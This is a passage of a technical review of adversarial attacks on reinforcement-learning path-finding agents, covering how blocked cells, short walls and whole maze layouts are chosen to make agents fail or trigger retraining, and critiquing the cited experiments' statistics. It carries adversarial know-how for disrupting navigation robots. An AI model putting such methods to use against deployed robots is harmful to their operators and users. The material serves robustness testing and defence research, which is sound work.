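$$p_a = \omega_1 e_a + \omega_2 d'_{1} + \omega_3 d'_{2} + \omega_4 \theta'$$

Here $e_a$ is the energy-point factor, $d'_1$ and $d'_2$ are the two distances, and $\theta'$ is the angle. The primes presumably mark rescaled values, since the raw distances can reach 54 on a 28 × 28 map while an angle in radians is at most $\pi$. Xiang and colleagues call $p_a$ the probability that an obstacle at $a$ will interfere. The attacker takes the ten cells with the highest $p_a$.

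The weights come from *principal component analysis*, a standard method that finds the weighted combination of the four measurements that varies most from cell to cell. If two measurements tend to rise and fall together, as the distances to the route and to the key point might, both will usually get large weights.

Principal component analysis is an odd way to predict whether an attack will succeed, because it does not use the outcomes. A factor that varies a lot across the map would get a large weight even if it had no effect on the agent. Fitting the weights to a record of which obstacles had worked would be more direct. The formula also does not keep $p_a$ between 0 and 1, so $p_a$ is better read as a ranking score than as a probability.

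With suitable settings, the method's precision reached 70%, meaning that about seven in ten of the cells it picked interfered with the agent. This is useful if few cells on the map have any effect, but much less so if half of them do. Testing randomly chosen cells would show which is the case. The survey mentions a "guaranteed recall" without giving a figure. Recall is the share of all effective cells that the method finds, so picking only ten cells limits it. If 40 cells on a map would disturb the agent, ten choices can include at most a quarter of them.

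### Deep Q-networks: near-ties between right and down

On a grid map, the victim, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates four Q-values for each cell, one for each direction. In *Adversarial Examples Construction Towards White-Box Q Table Variation in DQN Pathfinding Training*, Bai, Niu and colleagues (2018) looked for two patterns in these values.

One pattern marks places where the agent's preference is about to change. A cell is on a *boundary line* if its preferred direction differs from that of at least one of its four neighbours. Among all cells, the attacker also finds those with the smallest gap between the Q-values for "down" and "right":

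$$\Delta Q = |Q_{\text{down}} - Q_{\text{right}}|$$

A cell is suspect if it lies on a boundary line and its gap is among the smallest 3%. The idea is that the agent is nearly indifferent there, so a small change could send it another way.

The other pattern is a sharp bend in the values along the route. Each cell on the route becomes a point in three dimensions: its column, its row and its highest Q-value. Lines between successive points form a path that climbs towards the goal. The attacker measures the angle $\theta$ between neighbouring lines with direction vectors $s_1$ and $s_2$,

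$$\cos\theta = \frac{|s_1 \cdot s_2|}{|s_1|\,|s_2|}$$

and marks the largest 1% of angles. A large angle means that the value starts to climb much faster or much more slowly from one step to the next.

Chen and colleagues reproduce the results for seven cells on one map. All seven are on a boundary line, and they appear in order of their gap:

| Cell | Highest Q-value | Gap between down and right | On the route | Angle | Rank by angle | Obstacle interfered |
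|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | 90.22 | 0.020 | Yes | 74° | – | Yes |
| (4, 10) | 140.77 | 0.162 | No | – | – | Yes |
| (2, 3) | 60.91 | 0.221 | Yes | 75° | – | Yes |
| (3, 4) | 71.44 | 0.320 | Yes | 69° | 3 | Yes |
| (5, 6) | 109.00 | 0.360 | Yes | 84° | 1 | Yes |
| (0, 2) | 48.46 | 0.465 | Yes | 71° | – | Yes |
| (6, 7) | 126.34 | 0.699 | Yes | 77° | 2 | No |

At (4, 5), the Q-values for down and right differ by only 0.02, while the highest Q-value is about 90. The largest gap relative to the highest Q-value, at (0, 2), is below 1%. Six of the seven cells interfered with the agent when blocked individually. The exception, (6, 7), has the largest absolute gap, which fits the theory, though one cell is weak evidence. The obstacle at (4, 10), chosen using the Q-values, worked although it was not on the agent's route. A search along the route would have missed this cell.

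The angles helped less. Two of the three cells ranked by angle worked, but so did all four unranked cells. The ranking is also puzzling, because (3, 4) is third with 69° while three cells with larger angles are unranked. Either the table contains an error or the ranking used something besides the angle.

The angle also depends on the scale of the rewards, which makes an angle of 84° in one system hard to compare with an angle of 84° in another. Suppose the highest Q-value rises by 5 on one step to the right and by 10 on the next. The angle between the two lines is 5.6°. If the designer divides every reward by ten, the agent's best route stays the same, but the Q-values rise by 0.5 and 1, and the angle becomes 18.4°.

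The gap compares only "down" and "right", which suits a map where the goal lies below and to the right of the start. The table fits such a layout, since the highest Q-values rise steadily with the sum of the two coordinates. On a map where the agent also has to go left or up, this comparison would miss near-ties between other directions.

Near-ties are also very common on open ground. On the three-by-three grid from the beginning of this report, where the goal is up and to the right, four squares have exactly equal Q-values for "up" and "right", because both moves bring the agent one step closer. Besides the start, (2, 1) is the only one of these squares on the agent's route, so it is the only one of the other three where an obstacle would stop an agent with a fixed policy. An obstacle at (3, 1) or (3, 2) would also stop it, but neither square has a tie. In a trained DQN, small estimation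 errors would decide which of the tied squares ranked first.

### What the attacker needs to know

The methods make different demands on the attacker:

| Method | Victim | Map, start and goal | Agent's route | Victim's Q-values | Classification in the 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2017 | VIN | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Black-box |
| Xiang and colleagues, 2018 | Q-learning | Needed | Needed | Absent from the four factors | White-box |
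| Bai and colleagues, 2018 | DQN | Needed | Needed for the angles | Needed for every cell | White-box |

The survey lists Q-values among the inputs of the attack on Q-learning, which would explain why Chen and colleagues class it as white-box. But all four factors are geometric, so an attacker who knew the map and had seen the agent's route could calculate them. In practice, this method has more in common with the black-box attack on VINs than with Bai and colleagues' attack, which is the only one of the three that clearly needs the victim's value estimates.

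Even that attack does not require reading the network's parameters if a query returns all four Q-values. Most robots, however, would show only the chosen move. An attacker could still draw the boundary lines by placing a copy of the agent on each cell and noting which way it moves, but could not measure the gaps between Q-values.

An outsider who has a floor plan and watches a robot make one trip has most of what the two geometric methods require. The VIN results suggest that this information is useful to an attacker, since an obstacle placed using it succeeded on about a third of maps. However, the attacker must have seen the route for that particular start and destination.

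The published success rates cannot be used to rank the three methods. The 36.7% for the VIN, the 70% for Q-learning and the six cells out of seven for the DQN were measured on different agents and maps, with different definitions of success. A fair comparison would use all three methods to choose cells on the same maps against the same agent, with random cells as a control. It would also show whether reading the Q-values gives the attacker any advantage over knowing only the route.

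### Failures that disappear with more training

Chen and colleagues report that the accuracy of the attack on the DQN falls as the agent trains longer. With enough training, the agent still settles on a path despite the obstacle, though it learns less efficiently. *A Survey of Attack, Defense and Related Security Analysis* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) classifies this method as an attack on training because the obstacle slows the agent's search for the best route but does not stop the agent from finding it.

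The agent gets past the obstacle the same way the Q-learning agent did on the small grid. Failed attempts lower the Q-value of the blocked move until another direction has a higher one. The agent then reaches cells it used to ignore, and the goal's reward gradually raises the values along the new route.

Whether the attack appears to succeed therefore depends on when the researcher checks. On the small grid, the agent turned away from the wall after five bumps and started to find its way round, so a researcher who stopped the experiment after four would record a successful attack.

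Part of the effect that Bai and colleagues measured is therefore slower learning. This is still a problem, especially for a physical robot that learns by driving into things, but it differs from a lasting failure. Counting how many more training attempts the agent needs than on the clean map would measure the slowdown better than a yes/no result at an arbitrary moment.

The same doubt applies to the 70% for Q-learning if the agent was still updating its Q-table. The VIN, however, would not have improved with more time on the altered map, because its training ended before the obstacles appeared and its parameters stayed fixed during the test.

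### How far the results carry beyond small maps

The experiments on the VIN and Q-learning used maps of 28 × 28 cells, and those on the DQN used maps of 16 × 16 and 17 × 17. Chen and colleagues consider these maps too small to establish how accurate the methods are, and recommend testing on a range of sizes. They tested the wall-placing attack against A3C agents on maps of up to 100 × 100, so the same criticism does not apply to it.

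The effect of several thresholds depends on the size of the map. Three percent of a 16 × 16 map is seven or eight cells, which is about the number in the published table. On a 100 × 100 map it is 300 cells, too many to single out as weak points. The 2017 score for VINs has a term that grows without limit with distance from the destination, so on a large map it could outweigh the other two terms unless the attacker reduced its weight. Wang and colleagues note that their limit of four cells for telling a fork from a detour also depends on map size.

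Ranking cells also saves little effort on small maps. An attacker with a simulator and a trained agent could block each of the 256 cells of a 16 × 16 map in turn, as Vemprala and Kapoor did with a planner, and would find even the effective cells that a formula misses. Ranking saves more effort when the map is large, each trial requires new training, or the attacker has no copy of the agent.

Researchers still use small grids, but mostly to test reliability, and often without ranking the cells they block. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a test that blocks seven random cells of an 8 × 8 grid, excluding the start and goal. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the test map has obstacles in four cells across the best route from training, and with some settings the agent ends up in a loop. The paper treats freeing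 even a single cell as a major change for an agent trained on only one version of the map.

An attacker hardly needs a formula for choosing which cell to block when the agent follows a fixed policy learned on one map, because any obstacle on the agent's usual route is likely to stop it. The choice matters more against an agent that replans, such as a value iteration network, or one that keeps learning.

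## Placing short walls against A3C agents with full access to the model

An agent can get past a single blocked cell with one step to the side, but a short wall, or baffle, takes several in a row, which is harder for an agent with a fixed policy. In 2018, Chen and colleagues published the Common Dominant Adversarial Examples Generation Method (CDG), a procedure for placing baffles against A3C agents. They report that more than 90% of the walls it generates make the agent fail or arrive late. That figure is hard to interpret because they did not test walls in other positions for comparison.

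### From the critic's values to a set of walls

Chen and colleagues started with walls they already knew worked. On the map they show, these walls all lay across one strip. They plotted the critic's values for that map as contour lines and found that the strip followed the direction in which the value rises fastest. They named this strip the *gradient band*. CDG looks for the band on a new map and draws walls across it.

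It first reads the critic's value $V(x,y)$ for every square and turns the values upside down:

$$V_{\text{new}}(x,y) = V_{\max} - V(x,y)$$

In a trained agent, the original values are lowest near the start and near obstacles, and highest near the goal. Flipping them makes the goal the lowest point on the map, which allows the use of gradient descent, a standard method for finding a minimum. The flip has no other effect, since steepest ascent on the original values would trace the same line.

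From the start, the method repeatedly moves in the steepest downhill direction:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha_x \frac{\partial V_{\text{new}}}{\partial x}, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k - \alpha_y \frac{\partial V_{\text{new}}}{\partial y}$$

It chooses the step sizes $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ that lead to the lowest point in that direction, and stops when the drop falls below a set threshold. The points it has passed through mark the middle of the band. A least-squares fit turns them into a smooth curve, $p(x) = a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_kx^k$, by choosing the coefficients that minimize the squared vertical gaps between the points and the curve:

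$$R^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,y_i - p(x_i)\,\right]^2$$

The obstacles already on the map determine how wide the band is. The method measures the distance from each obstacle's edge points to the curve and picks the closest edge point above the curve and the closest one below it. Copies of the curve through these two points form the boundaries:

$$y = p(x) + U, \qquad y = p(x) + L$$

Here $U$ is the upward shift and $L$, a negative number, is the downward shift. If all the obstacles lie on one side of the curve, the method uses a corner of the map to set the other boundary.

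Finally, CDG draws a vertical wall across the band at each $x$ and a horizontal wall at each $y$, starting from 1. The goal on the published 20 × 20 maps is at (19, 19), so the squares are numbered from 0, and an $N \times N$ map has $2(N-1)$ candidate walls. The trained agent attempts the map once with each wall, and Chen and colleagues keep the walls that score above zero on $F$, which combines lateness and distance from the goal.

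### A worked example

Suppose a 20 × 20 map has its start at (0, 0) and its goal at (19, 19). For illustration, with numbers that do not come from the experiments, suppose also that the fitted curve is the line $y = x$ and the nearest obstacle edges lie on the lines $y = x + 4$ and $y = x - 3$. The vertical wall at $x = 8$ then runs from $y = 5$ to $y = 12$, and the horizontal wall at $y = 8$ runs from $x = 4$ to $x = 11$. There are 38 candidate walls. Most are seven units long, but the edge of the map shortens those near the corners. For example, the vertical wall at $x = 18$ runs only from $y = 15$ to $y = 19$.

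If the agent can move up, down, left and right, the shortest route on this map takes 38 moves. The wall at $x = 8$ doesn't have to lengthen the route, because an agent that goes right along $y = 0$ and then straight up still arrives after 38 moves, provided no other obstacle is in the way. A failure to arrive would therefore be due to the agent's choice of moves.

Suppose there are no obstacles above the line. The corner on the open side is (0, 19), so the upper boundary becomes $y = x + 19$, and the wall at $x = 8$ runs from 5 to the edge of the map at 19. The published formula for this case, however, takes the smaller of the two values that the corners (19, 0) and (0, 19) give, which for this line are −19 and 19. Choosing −19 would put the "upper" boundary below the line. Reimplementations on maps laid out like this one can avoid this by using the corner on the open side.

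The polynomial can also fit the route poorly, because it has only one $y$ for each $x$ and can't follow a vertical stretch. On one of the maps for which Chen and colleagues list results, one agent stopped at (6, 0) and another at (19, 11). These positions suggest a route that runs along one edge of the map and then vertically up another.

### Why a longer wall holds the agent for longer

An A3C agent samples its moves from a probability distribution, so it does not push against a wall forever. A simple model shows how long it may take to get free. Suppose a vertical wall blocks an agent heading right. At every square along the wall, the agent tries to move right 97% of the time and each of the other three directions 1% of the time. It arrives at the middle of the wall and gets past once it has drifted beyond either end.

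Only 2% of the agent's moves are up or down, and the two directions are equally likely, so these moves tend to cancel out. To get past an end of a wall that covers an odd number $\ell$ of squares, the agent needs an average of $((\ell+1)/2)^2$ moves up or down.

| Squares the wall covers | Average up-or-down moves needed | Average total moves at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 |
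| 7 | 16 | 800 |

The trip takes 38 moves on a clear map, so even the three-square wall makes it several times longer. The average delay grows roughly with the square of the wall's length, which is why a wall does more damage than a single blocked cell. In the model, whether an agent counts as late or stuck depends on chance and the time limit, which explains how walls on the same map can produce both late arrivals and agents that never arrive. A real agent's probabilities would differ from square to square, so its delays could be much shorter or longer.

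### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 maps at each of ten sizes, from 10 × 10 to 100 × 100, with randomly placed obstacles. For each map, they used an agent trained on the clean version. Their main result is generation precision, the share of generated walls that make the agent fail or arrive late. They describe each figure as an average over 1,000 maps. The table's last column compares each figure with the nearest result that a single map could produce.

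| Map size | Walls per map | Generation precision | Nearest whole number of walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 18 | 94.44% | 17 (94.44%) |
| 20 × 20 | 38 | 96.59% | 37 (97.37%) |
| 30 × 30 | 58 | 94.83% | 55 (94.83%) |
| 40 × 40 | 78 | 95.15% | 74 (94.87%) |
| 50 × 50 | 98 | 94.90% | 93 (94.90%) |
| 60 × 60 | 118 | 93.22% | 110 (93.22%) |
| 70 × 70 | 138 | 93.48% | 129 (93.48%) |
| 80 × 80 | 158 | 92.77% | 147 (93.04%) |
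| 90 × 90 | 178 | 92.70% | 165 (92.70%) |
| 100 × 100 | 198 | 91.91% | 182 (91.92%) |

The attack works almost as well on much larger maps. Its precision is highest on the 20 × 20 maps, at 96.59%, and lowest on the 100 × 100 maps, at 91.91%.

However, six of the ten figures match, to two decimal places, a whole number of walls on one map. An average over 1,000 maps would have less than a 2% chance of such a match at each of these sizes. Chen and colleagues also write that they found only two failed walls on maps of 20 × 20, whereas a precision of 96.59% over 1,000 such maps would mean about 1,300.

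The full experiment would also have involved 1.08 million walls, and the paper lists one desktop computer as its hardware. At 30 seconds per wall, running them one after another would take just over a year. At least some of the published figures therefore seem to be either counts from a single map or results of a calculation that the paper doesn't describe.

If the 94.44% success rate means 17 of 18 walls worked, one more failure would have lowered it to 88.89%, so the differences between the smaller maps mean little.

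The walls that failed tended to be close to the start or the goal, but the sample is small. Chen and colleagues show 14 failures: the two on 20 × 20 maps and four chosen at random from each of three larger map sizes. They do not report how many walls in the same areas succeeded. The walls may have failed because the edge of the map cuts them short, as it does in the worked example.

### What "high confidence" means

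Chen and colleagues conclude that CDG generates working attacks "with a high confidence", by which they mean that a large share of the walls succeeded. A success rate such as 91.91% is different from a statistical confidence level, which is how often a method of calculating ranges would produce a range that contains the true value.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. If the 10 × 10 result did come from one map, and each wall counts as an independent trial, the 95% interval runs from about 73% to nearly 100%. That interval would still apply to only one trained agent, and a second agent trained on the same map could learn a different route and have different weak points.

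### The missing comparison with other walls

Chen and colleagues report no results for walls in random positions, but the 20 × 20 example allows a rough estimate. A wall seven squares long can occupy 532 positions between the map's squares. If the agent climbs the diagonal like a staircase, 194 of these positions, or 36%, block one of its moves. If every wall across the route stopped the agent and no other wall did, random placement would succeed 36% of the time and CDG would nearly always succeed. CDG would then do much better than chance, but so would any method that put walls across the route. A second control, with walls at random points along the agent's route, would show whether using the critic's values improves the placement.

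Wang and Liu did include random placement in their Overcooked experiments. Their attack also uses the victim's network. It records the agent's normal play and estimates how much each permitted change, such as placing an onion on a counter, would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions. It then combines the changes with the largest estimated effects, up to three.

In one kitchen, agents scored 341.8 on average without any changes, 88.4 with random changes and 36.8 with changes chosen by the attack. Across the six kitchens, random changes caused between 83% and 97% of the loss that the full attack caused. Choosing the changes still made a clear difference, often removing most of the score that remained after random changes. Short walls placed at random might do similarly well, although a wall across a corridor is a different kind of obstacle from an onion on a counter.

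Chen and colleagues also don't describe a systematic check that the goal remains reachable. The Q-learning agent got around their walls, but they don't say on how many maps they tried it. The geometry offers some further evidence that the goal can still be reached. If the fitted curve is a straight line, no obstacle edge lies inside the band, so a wall in a two-sided band can touch an obstacle only at its ends. Most walls will have open ground at both ends. A wall in a one-sided band reaches the edge of the map and leaves only one end open, so it is more likely to close off the goal.

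### A steep gradient or a memorized map

Chen and colleagues' rule puts a wall where the critic's value rises fastest. A well-trained agent tends to move to the neighbouring square with the best prospects, and the critic's values reflect where it normally goes, so following the steepest rise in value from the start also traces the agent's usual route. The rule may therefore amount to putting a wall across that route.

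Walls near the goal were among those that tended to fail, although they should have worked especially well if steepness itself mattered. On the three-by-three grid from the beginning of this report, the values along the route are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the value rises more with each step toward the goal.

A simpler explanation is that the agent has memorized one map. The critic's values rise towards the goal, even though the agent's local readings, such as which directions are open, are the same on most open squares. A critic that received only these readings would give all those squares the same value, so the network must also receive the agent's position, or information that determines it. It has learned the value of each position on this map. During training, the agent never met a wall in the middle of the band, so it didn't learn what to do there.

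Memorization could also explain why the attacks failed near the start and the goal. Every training run begins at the start and every successful one ends at the goal, so the agent has probably tried more of the squares there, including those off its usual route, and learned more ways through. Nobody has tested this on Chen and colleagues' agents.

Two studies from 2018 show that A3C agents do memorize mazes. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on grid mazes in which they had to collect some objects and avoid others. The highest possible score was 2.1. They used two kinds of network. One connects every unit in a layer to every unit in the next, while the other, a convolutional network, applies the same small filters to every part of the maze. In the simplest type of maze, the best agents scored as follows:

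| Mazes used in training | Score on those mazes | Score on new mazes, fully connected network | Score on new mazes, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

All these agents scored perfectly on their training mazes, but those trained on only ten did badly in other mazes. In another test, Zhang and colleagues randomly made each individual object good or bad, so the agents had no general rule to learn. They still scored 2.1 on ten training mazes.

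Zhang and colleagues also tried to expose memorization without new mazes, by starting agents from random squares or by making the environment repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Agents that had memorized their mazes still did well in both tests. Doing well on the clean map, even with some randomness added, therefore doesn't show that an agent can find its way on an altered one.

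Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, gave A3C agents a first-person view of a three-dimensional maze. When the map and the goal stayed the same throughout training and testing, the agents took close to the shortest path. The researchers then trained agents on up to 1,000 mazes and tested them on 100 new ones. In the new mazes, the agents found the goal no faster on later trips than on the first, so there was no sign that they remembered the layout.

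The two studies found somewhat different benefits from more varied training. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, agents' scores on new mazes kept rising as the number of training mazes increased to 10,000. Dhiman and colleagues saw an improvement from 10 to 100 training mazes, but none after that. Their task also requires an agent to remember a place it has just discovered, and agents didn't seem to learn that skill from training on more mazes.

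Experiments with the video game Breakout suggest that an unfamiliar obstacle can defeat an agent even if nobody chose its position to do harm. In *Schema Networks* (2017), an A3C agent trained on the standard game struggled when the game had a wall in the middle. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), Gamrian and Goldberg added a brick-sized rectangle to the background without changing the rules, and the agent's score fell from 302 to 3. They then used a second network to convert each altered picture into one that looked like the original game. The agent scored 362 with no further training, so it could still play but had not recognized the situation in the altered pictures.

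A rectangle in the background only changes the picture, while a baffle also blocks movement, so an agent facing a baffle has to act differently to succeed. In both cases, the agent had no reason to learn about obstacles that were absent in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of environments, tests for this difficulty. In one environment, the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the test then moves the bridge by one cell. The paper notes that the agent has trained on only one version of the lake, and that the test would not require very strong generalization if the agent had trained on many.

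The gradient band and memorization are compatible explanations, since the first describes where the agent is vulnerable and the second describes why, but they lead to different predictions for an agent trained on many maps. CDG's success rate should fall sharply against such an agent if memorization is the main cause, and stay high if the weakness lies in how A3C represents value. Chen and colleagues trained every agent on a single clean map, so their results can't show which prediction is right. The results are better evidence about agents trained on one map than about A3C as an algorithm.

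### One short wall that sets off retraining

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), from the same group, have a different aim in *Adversarial retraining attack of asynchronous advantage actor‐critic based pathfinding*. They target an agent that starts training again when it can't reach its goal and continues until it succeeds. They use the gradient band to place one short wall that triggers this retraining, and report a success rate of 95% with an average wall length of 2.95 units. They cite warehouses and autonomous vehicles that tow aircraft as examples of where path-finding agents matter.

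In the simple model above, an agent takes 200 moves on average to drift past a three-square wall, several times the length of a normal trip, even though a wall this short need not be hard to get around. An operator or a program that watches for delays could easily mistake the delay for a failure and start retraining.

Retraining the agent may take far longer than the delay caused by the wall. In the 2018 experiments, retraining on a 20 × 20 map with one added wall took about 500 seconds, while a normal trip took less than about 30. Starting from the trained network may not speed up retraining. When Gamrian and Goldberg continued to train their Breakout agent on the altered game, it learned no faster than a new agent, and in some cases more slowly. With the added rectangle, new agents reliably scored above 300, but agents that started from the old network struggled to pass 200 with the same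 amount of training.

A yes/no success rate describes this attack poorly, as it does the blocked cells that slow a deep Q-network's learning. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the immediate drop in performance separately from the recovery. They record how much performance the agent regains and how long that takes, which is the harm a retraining attack does. They compared DQN, PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C) on a grid, and the algorithms' ranking depended on which part of the task they altered. An algorithm that recovers quickly from one kind of change may therefore recover slowly from a new wall.

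The attack works by triggering retraining, so it does not apply to a robot with a fixed policy. It may also stop working after a while. Chen and colleagues found in 2018 that retraining on one wall protected agents against most other walls on the same map, so an attacker who moved the wall after each recovery would cause fewer and fewer delays.

### What an attacker can do with only a map

CDG counts as a white-box attack, but only its first stage needs access to the model.

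| Stage | What CDG uses | What an attacker without access could use |
|---|---|---|
| Find the middle of the band | The critic's value for every square | The agent's observed route, or a shortest path calculated from the map |
| Fit a curve to it | The points from the first stage | The same calculation |
| Set the width of the band | The positions of existing obstacles | The same calculation, with a map |
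| Draw the walls | The boundaries of the band | The same calculation |
| Test the walls | A trained agent and a simulator | Trials with the real agent, or no test at all |

The first stage doesn't need full access to the model. It uses only the critic, which guides training, and not the actor, which chooses the agent's moves. But a robot can run without its critic, so an attacker who copied the software from a finished robot might not find the values that CDG needs.

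An attacker who has watched the agent make one trip could fit the curve to that route instead of to the gradient band. If the band mostly just traces the agent's usual route, the walls should work about as well. The published experiments do not test this.

An attacker who has only the map has to guess the agent's route. Dhiman and colleagues' results suggest that an agent trained on one fixed map takes something close to the shortest path. That may be enough to predict its route in a narrow corridor, but not on open ground. An empty 20 × 20 grid has about 35 billion shortest routes between opposite corners, and the agent's usual route may be any of them. On a map with obstacles, the attacker could look for places that most of the shortest routes share, such as a gap between two obstacles.

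An attacker needs only one wall that works, so if more than 90% of the candidates work, the first choice will usually succeed and the final test adds little. Testing matters more when the attacker has guessed the route and expects many walls to miss it.

Someone who has the map and a simulator could also train a substitute agent and use its critic to choose where to place walls against the real one. Wang and Liu tried a similar approach in Overcooked, using changes chosen for one agent against others trained in the same way. These changes did less damage than ones chosen for the victim, but consistently more than random ones. On a grid map, the outcome would depend on whether the two agents had learned similar routes.

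## Searching for whole maze layouts that make an agent fail

An attacker who cannot read the victim's value estimates can still find a harmful layout by trial and error. The attacker changes some walls, runs the agent, keeps the change if the agent does worse, and repeats. This black-box method requires a copy of the agent and somewhere to run it, usually a simulator. Most researchers who use such searches want to test agents, so they let the search redesign the whole maze.

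Searching for difficult mazes does not require reinforcement learning. *Building a Better Mouse Maze* (Enright and Faben, 2016) describes using genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates from the best ones so far, to generate mazes that take a simulated mouse a long time to cross.

### The search loop and its cost

A simple version of the search has six steps:

1. Generate a random layout in which the agent can reach the goal.
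2. Run the agent in it $n$ times and record the average number of steps. A run that never arrives counts as the time limit.
3. Make $k$ copies of the layout, and add, move or remove a wall in each. Replace any copy that has no route to the goal.
4. Run the agent $n$ times in every copy.
5. Keep the layout with the highest average so far and return to step 3. Stop after $r$ rounds.
6. Run the agent again in the final layout, and report the failure rate from these new runs only.

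The last step guards against choosing layouts that look harmful only because the agent happened to have a few bad runs there. A search that always picks the worst result tends to pick such layouts.

The search takes about $k \times n \times r$ runs. Ten copies, with 50 runs in each and 20 rounds, require 10,000 runs, which take three and a half days on one machine at 30 seconds per run.

Fewer runs per layout would save time but make the comparisons less reliable. Suppose the agent fails 1% of the time in one layout and 3% of the time in another. After 50 runs in each, the second layout will have produced more failures only about 62% of the time. If failures are much rarer than this, almost every layout will produce none, and the search can't tell which layouts are worse. Counting the agent's steps helps because the number varies even when the agent always reaches the goal. However, it can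 lead the search to mazes that are long but cause no failures.

Testing random situations is even slower. If the agent fails in a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes, the first failure takes $1/\varepsilon$ episodes on average. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) includes an agent that failed about once in 110,000 episodes. The paper's solution is to train a predictor on the failures of weaker versions of the same agent, saved earlier in training, because they fail more often. The predictor then selects the situations in which to run the finished agent. Random testing needed 198 times as many episodes to find failures in one of the paper's test tasks, and 3,100 times as many in the other.

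### Mazes designed around the victim's habits

*Learning to Design Games* replaces random changes with a neural network that learns to build mazes. This generator starts with an empty grid and adds one wall at a time until it chooses to stop. It may not block the agent completely. It receives a reward only when the maze is finished, and the reward is higher if the agent needs more steps. The experiments used four kinds of agents on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8:

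| Victim | How it moves | Mazes the generator learned to build |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | Takes the shortest route | A long, narrow path without forks |
| Depth-first search | Enters unvisited cells, preferring east, then south, north and west, and backs out of dead ends | Large areas with a single entrance |
| Right-hand rule | Keeps a wall on its right | Highly symmetric mazes with zigzag walls |
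| DQN with a limited network or limited training | Usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, sometimes a random one | Many forks |

The depth-first agent visits every cell of a closed area twice, once on the way in and once on the way out, so it takes 40 moves to explore a dead-end area of 20 cells. An optimal agent would walk past the entrance and lose no time. A maze that badly delays one agent can therefore be harmless to another. The long path delays the optimal agent but causes no regret.

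Another experiment in the paper used "soft walls" on a 5 × 5 grid. Each cell had some probability of blocking an agent that tried to enter it. These probabilities had to add up to 1 over the grid, with at most 0.5 in any cell. The two best arrangements put 0.5 in both cells next to the start or in both cells next to the goal. Since the start and goal are in corners, the agent has to pass through one of the two cells, which adds one move on average. If the soft walls were anywhere else, it could avoid them by taking another route of the same length. The method found one of these arrangements against both the optimal agent and the DQN.

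Chen and colleagues' short walls, by contrast, often failed near the start and the goal, perhaps because they work only where the agent makes mistakes. A wall delays an agent that makes no mistakes only where no other route is as fast.

The generator learned steadily against the three agents with fixed rules but erratically against the DQN, which was also learning from the generated mazes. When the DQN suddenly improved, the generator's results could temporarily get worse. An attacker whose victim has finished training would not have this problem.

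### Simple mazes that defeat strong agents

Ruderman's human-level agents failed in simple three-dimensional mazes found by searching over layouts. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the search method as derivative-free optimization, which lowers the agent's expected reward without calculating how the reward depends on each wall. In the mazes it found, the probability of failure was close to 1. Random sampling almost never produced such a maze, so a conventional test on random mazes would probably have missed them.

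The failure rate stayed high even after many walls were removed, so the complexity of the mazes does not explain the failures. Memorization of a single map may explain the failures of Chen and colleagues' path-finders, but it is a poor explanation here because the mazes were procedurally generated. Ruderman and colleagues ask whether the usual range of mazes is biased. For example, a generator that nearly always produces dense mazes would give an agent little practice in open ones.

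The simplified mazes suggest that a few walls can be enough to defeat a strong agent. But they were made by removing walls from mazes that the search had designed as a whole, so adding the same number of walls to an ordinary map may be much less effective.

### Predicting failures without running the agent

An agent that behaves partly at random needs many runs in each layout. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, averaged the results of 50 episodes per maze. To reduce the number of runs, they trained a neural network to predict what the agent would do:

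1. Run the agent in random mazes and train the predictor on the results.
2. Search for new mazes using only predictions. Sort them by number of wall cells and predicted path length, keeping a solvable maze for each combination where possible.
3. Run the agent in a sample of these mazes, spread across the combinations.
4. Add the real results to the training data, retrain the predictor and return to step 2.

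The predictor first estimates how often the agent will visit each square, then uses this to estimate its path length. The maximum length, 648 steps, means the agent never reaches the goal. The length estimates were off by 97 steps on average, so they can guide a search, but only a real run can prove that the agent fails. A basic version without the visit estimates or the sampling in step 3 was off by 158 steps.

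The full method needed about 33,930 mazes to match the quality and variety that MAP-Elites, a similar search without a predictor, achieved with 100,000. At 50 episodes per maze, that is about 1.7 million episodes instead of 5 million. Both totals are for building a varied collection of mazes, and finding a single maze that defeats the agent would probably take far fewer episodes.

The victim was an agent trained with ACCEL, a method that makes small edits to training mazes to keep them challenging. It reached the goal in a maze cluttered with dead ends, but in a maze with very few walls it got stuck in the top half and ran out of time. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), which introduced ACCEL, notes that successful agents approximately follow the left-hand rule in mazes whose walls are all connected. This may explain the failure, because an agent that keeps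 a wall on its left can circle a detached wall forever. Bhatt and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Other methods use records from the agent's training. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) introduced Indago, which learns from the layouts in which an agent failed or succeeded during training, then searches for layouts in which the trained agent is likely to fail. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the training record. Its model predicts an episode step by step, including the agent's actions, and estimates whether the episode will end in failure. The search runs the agent only after choosing its final candidates.

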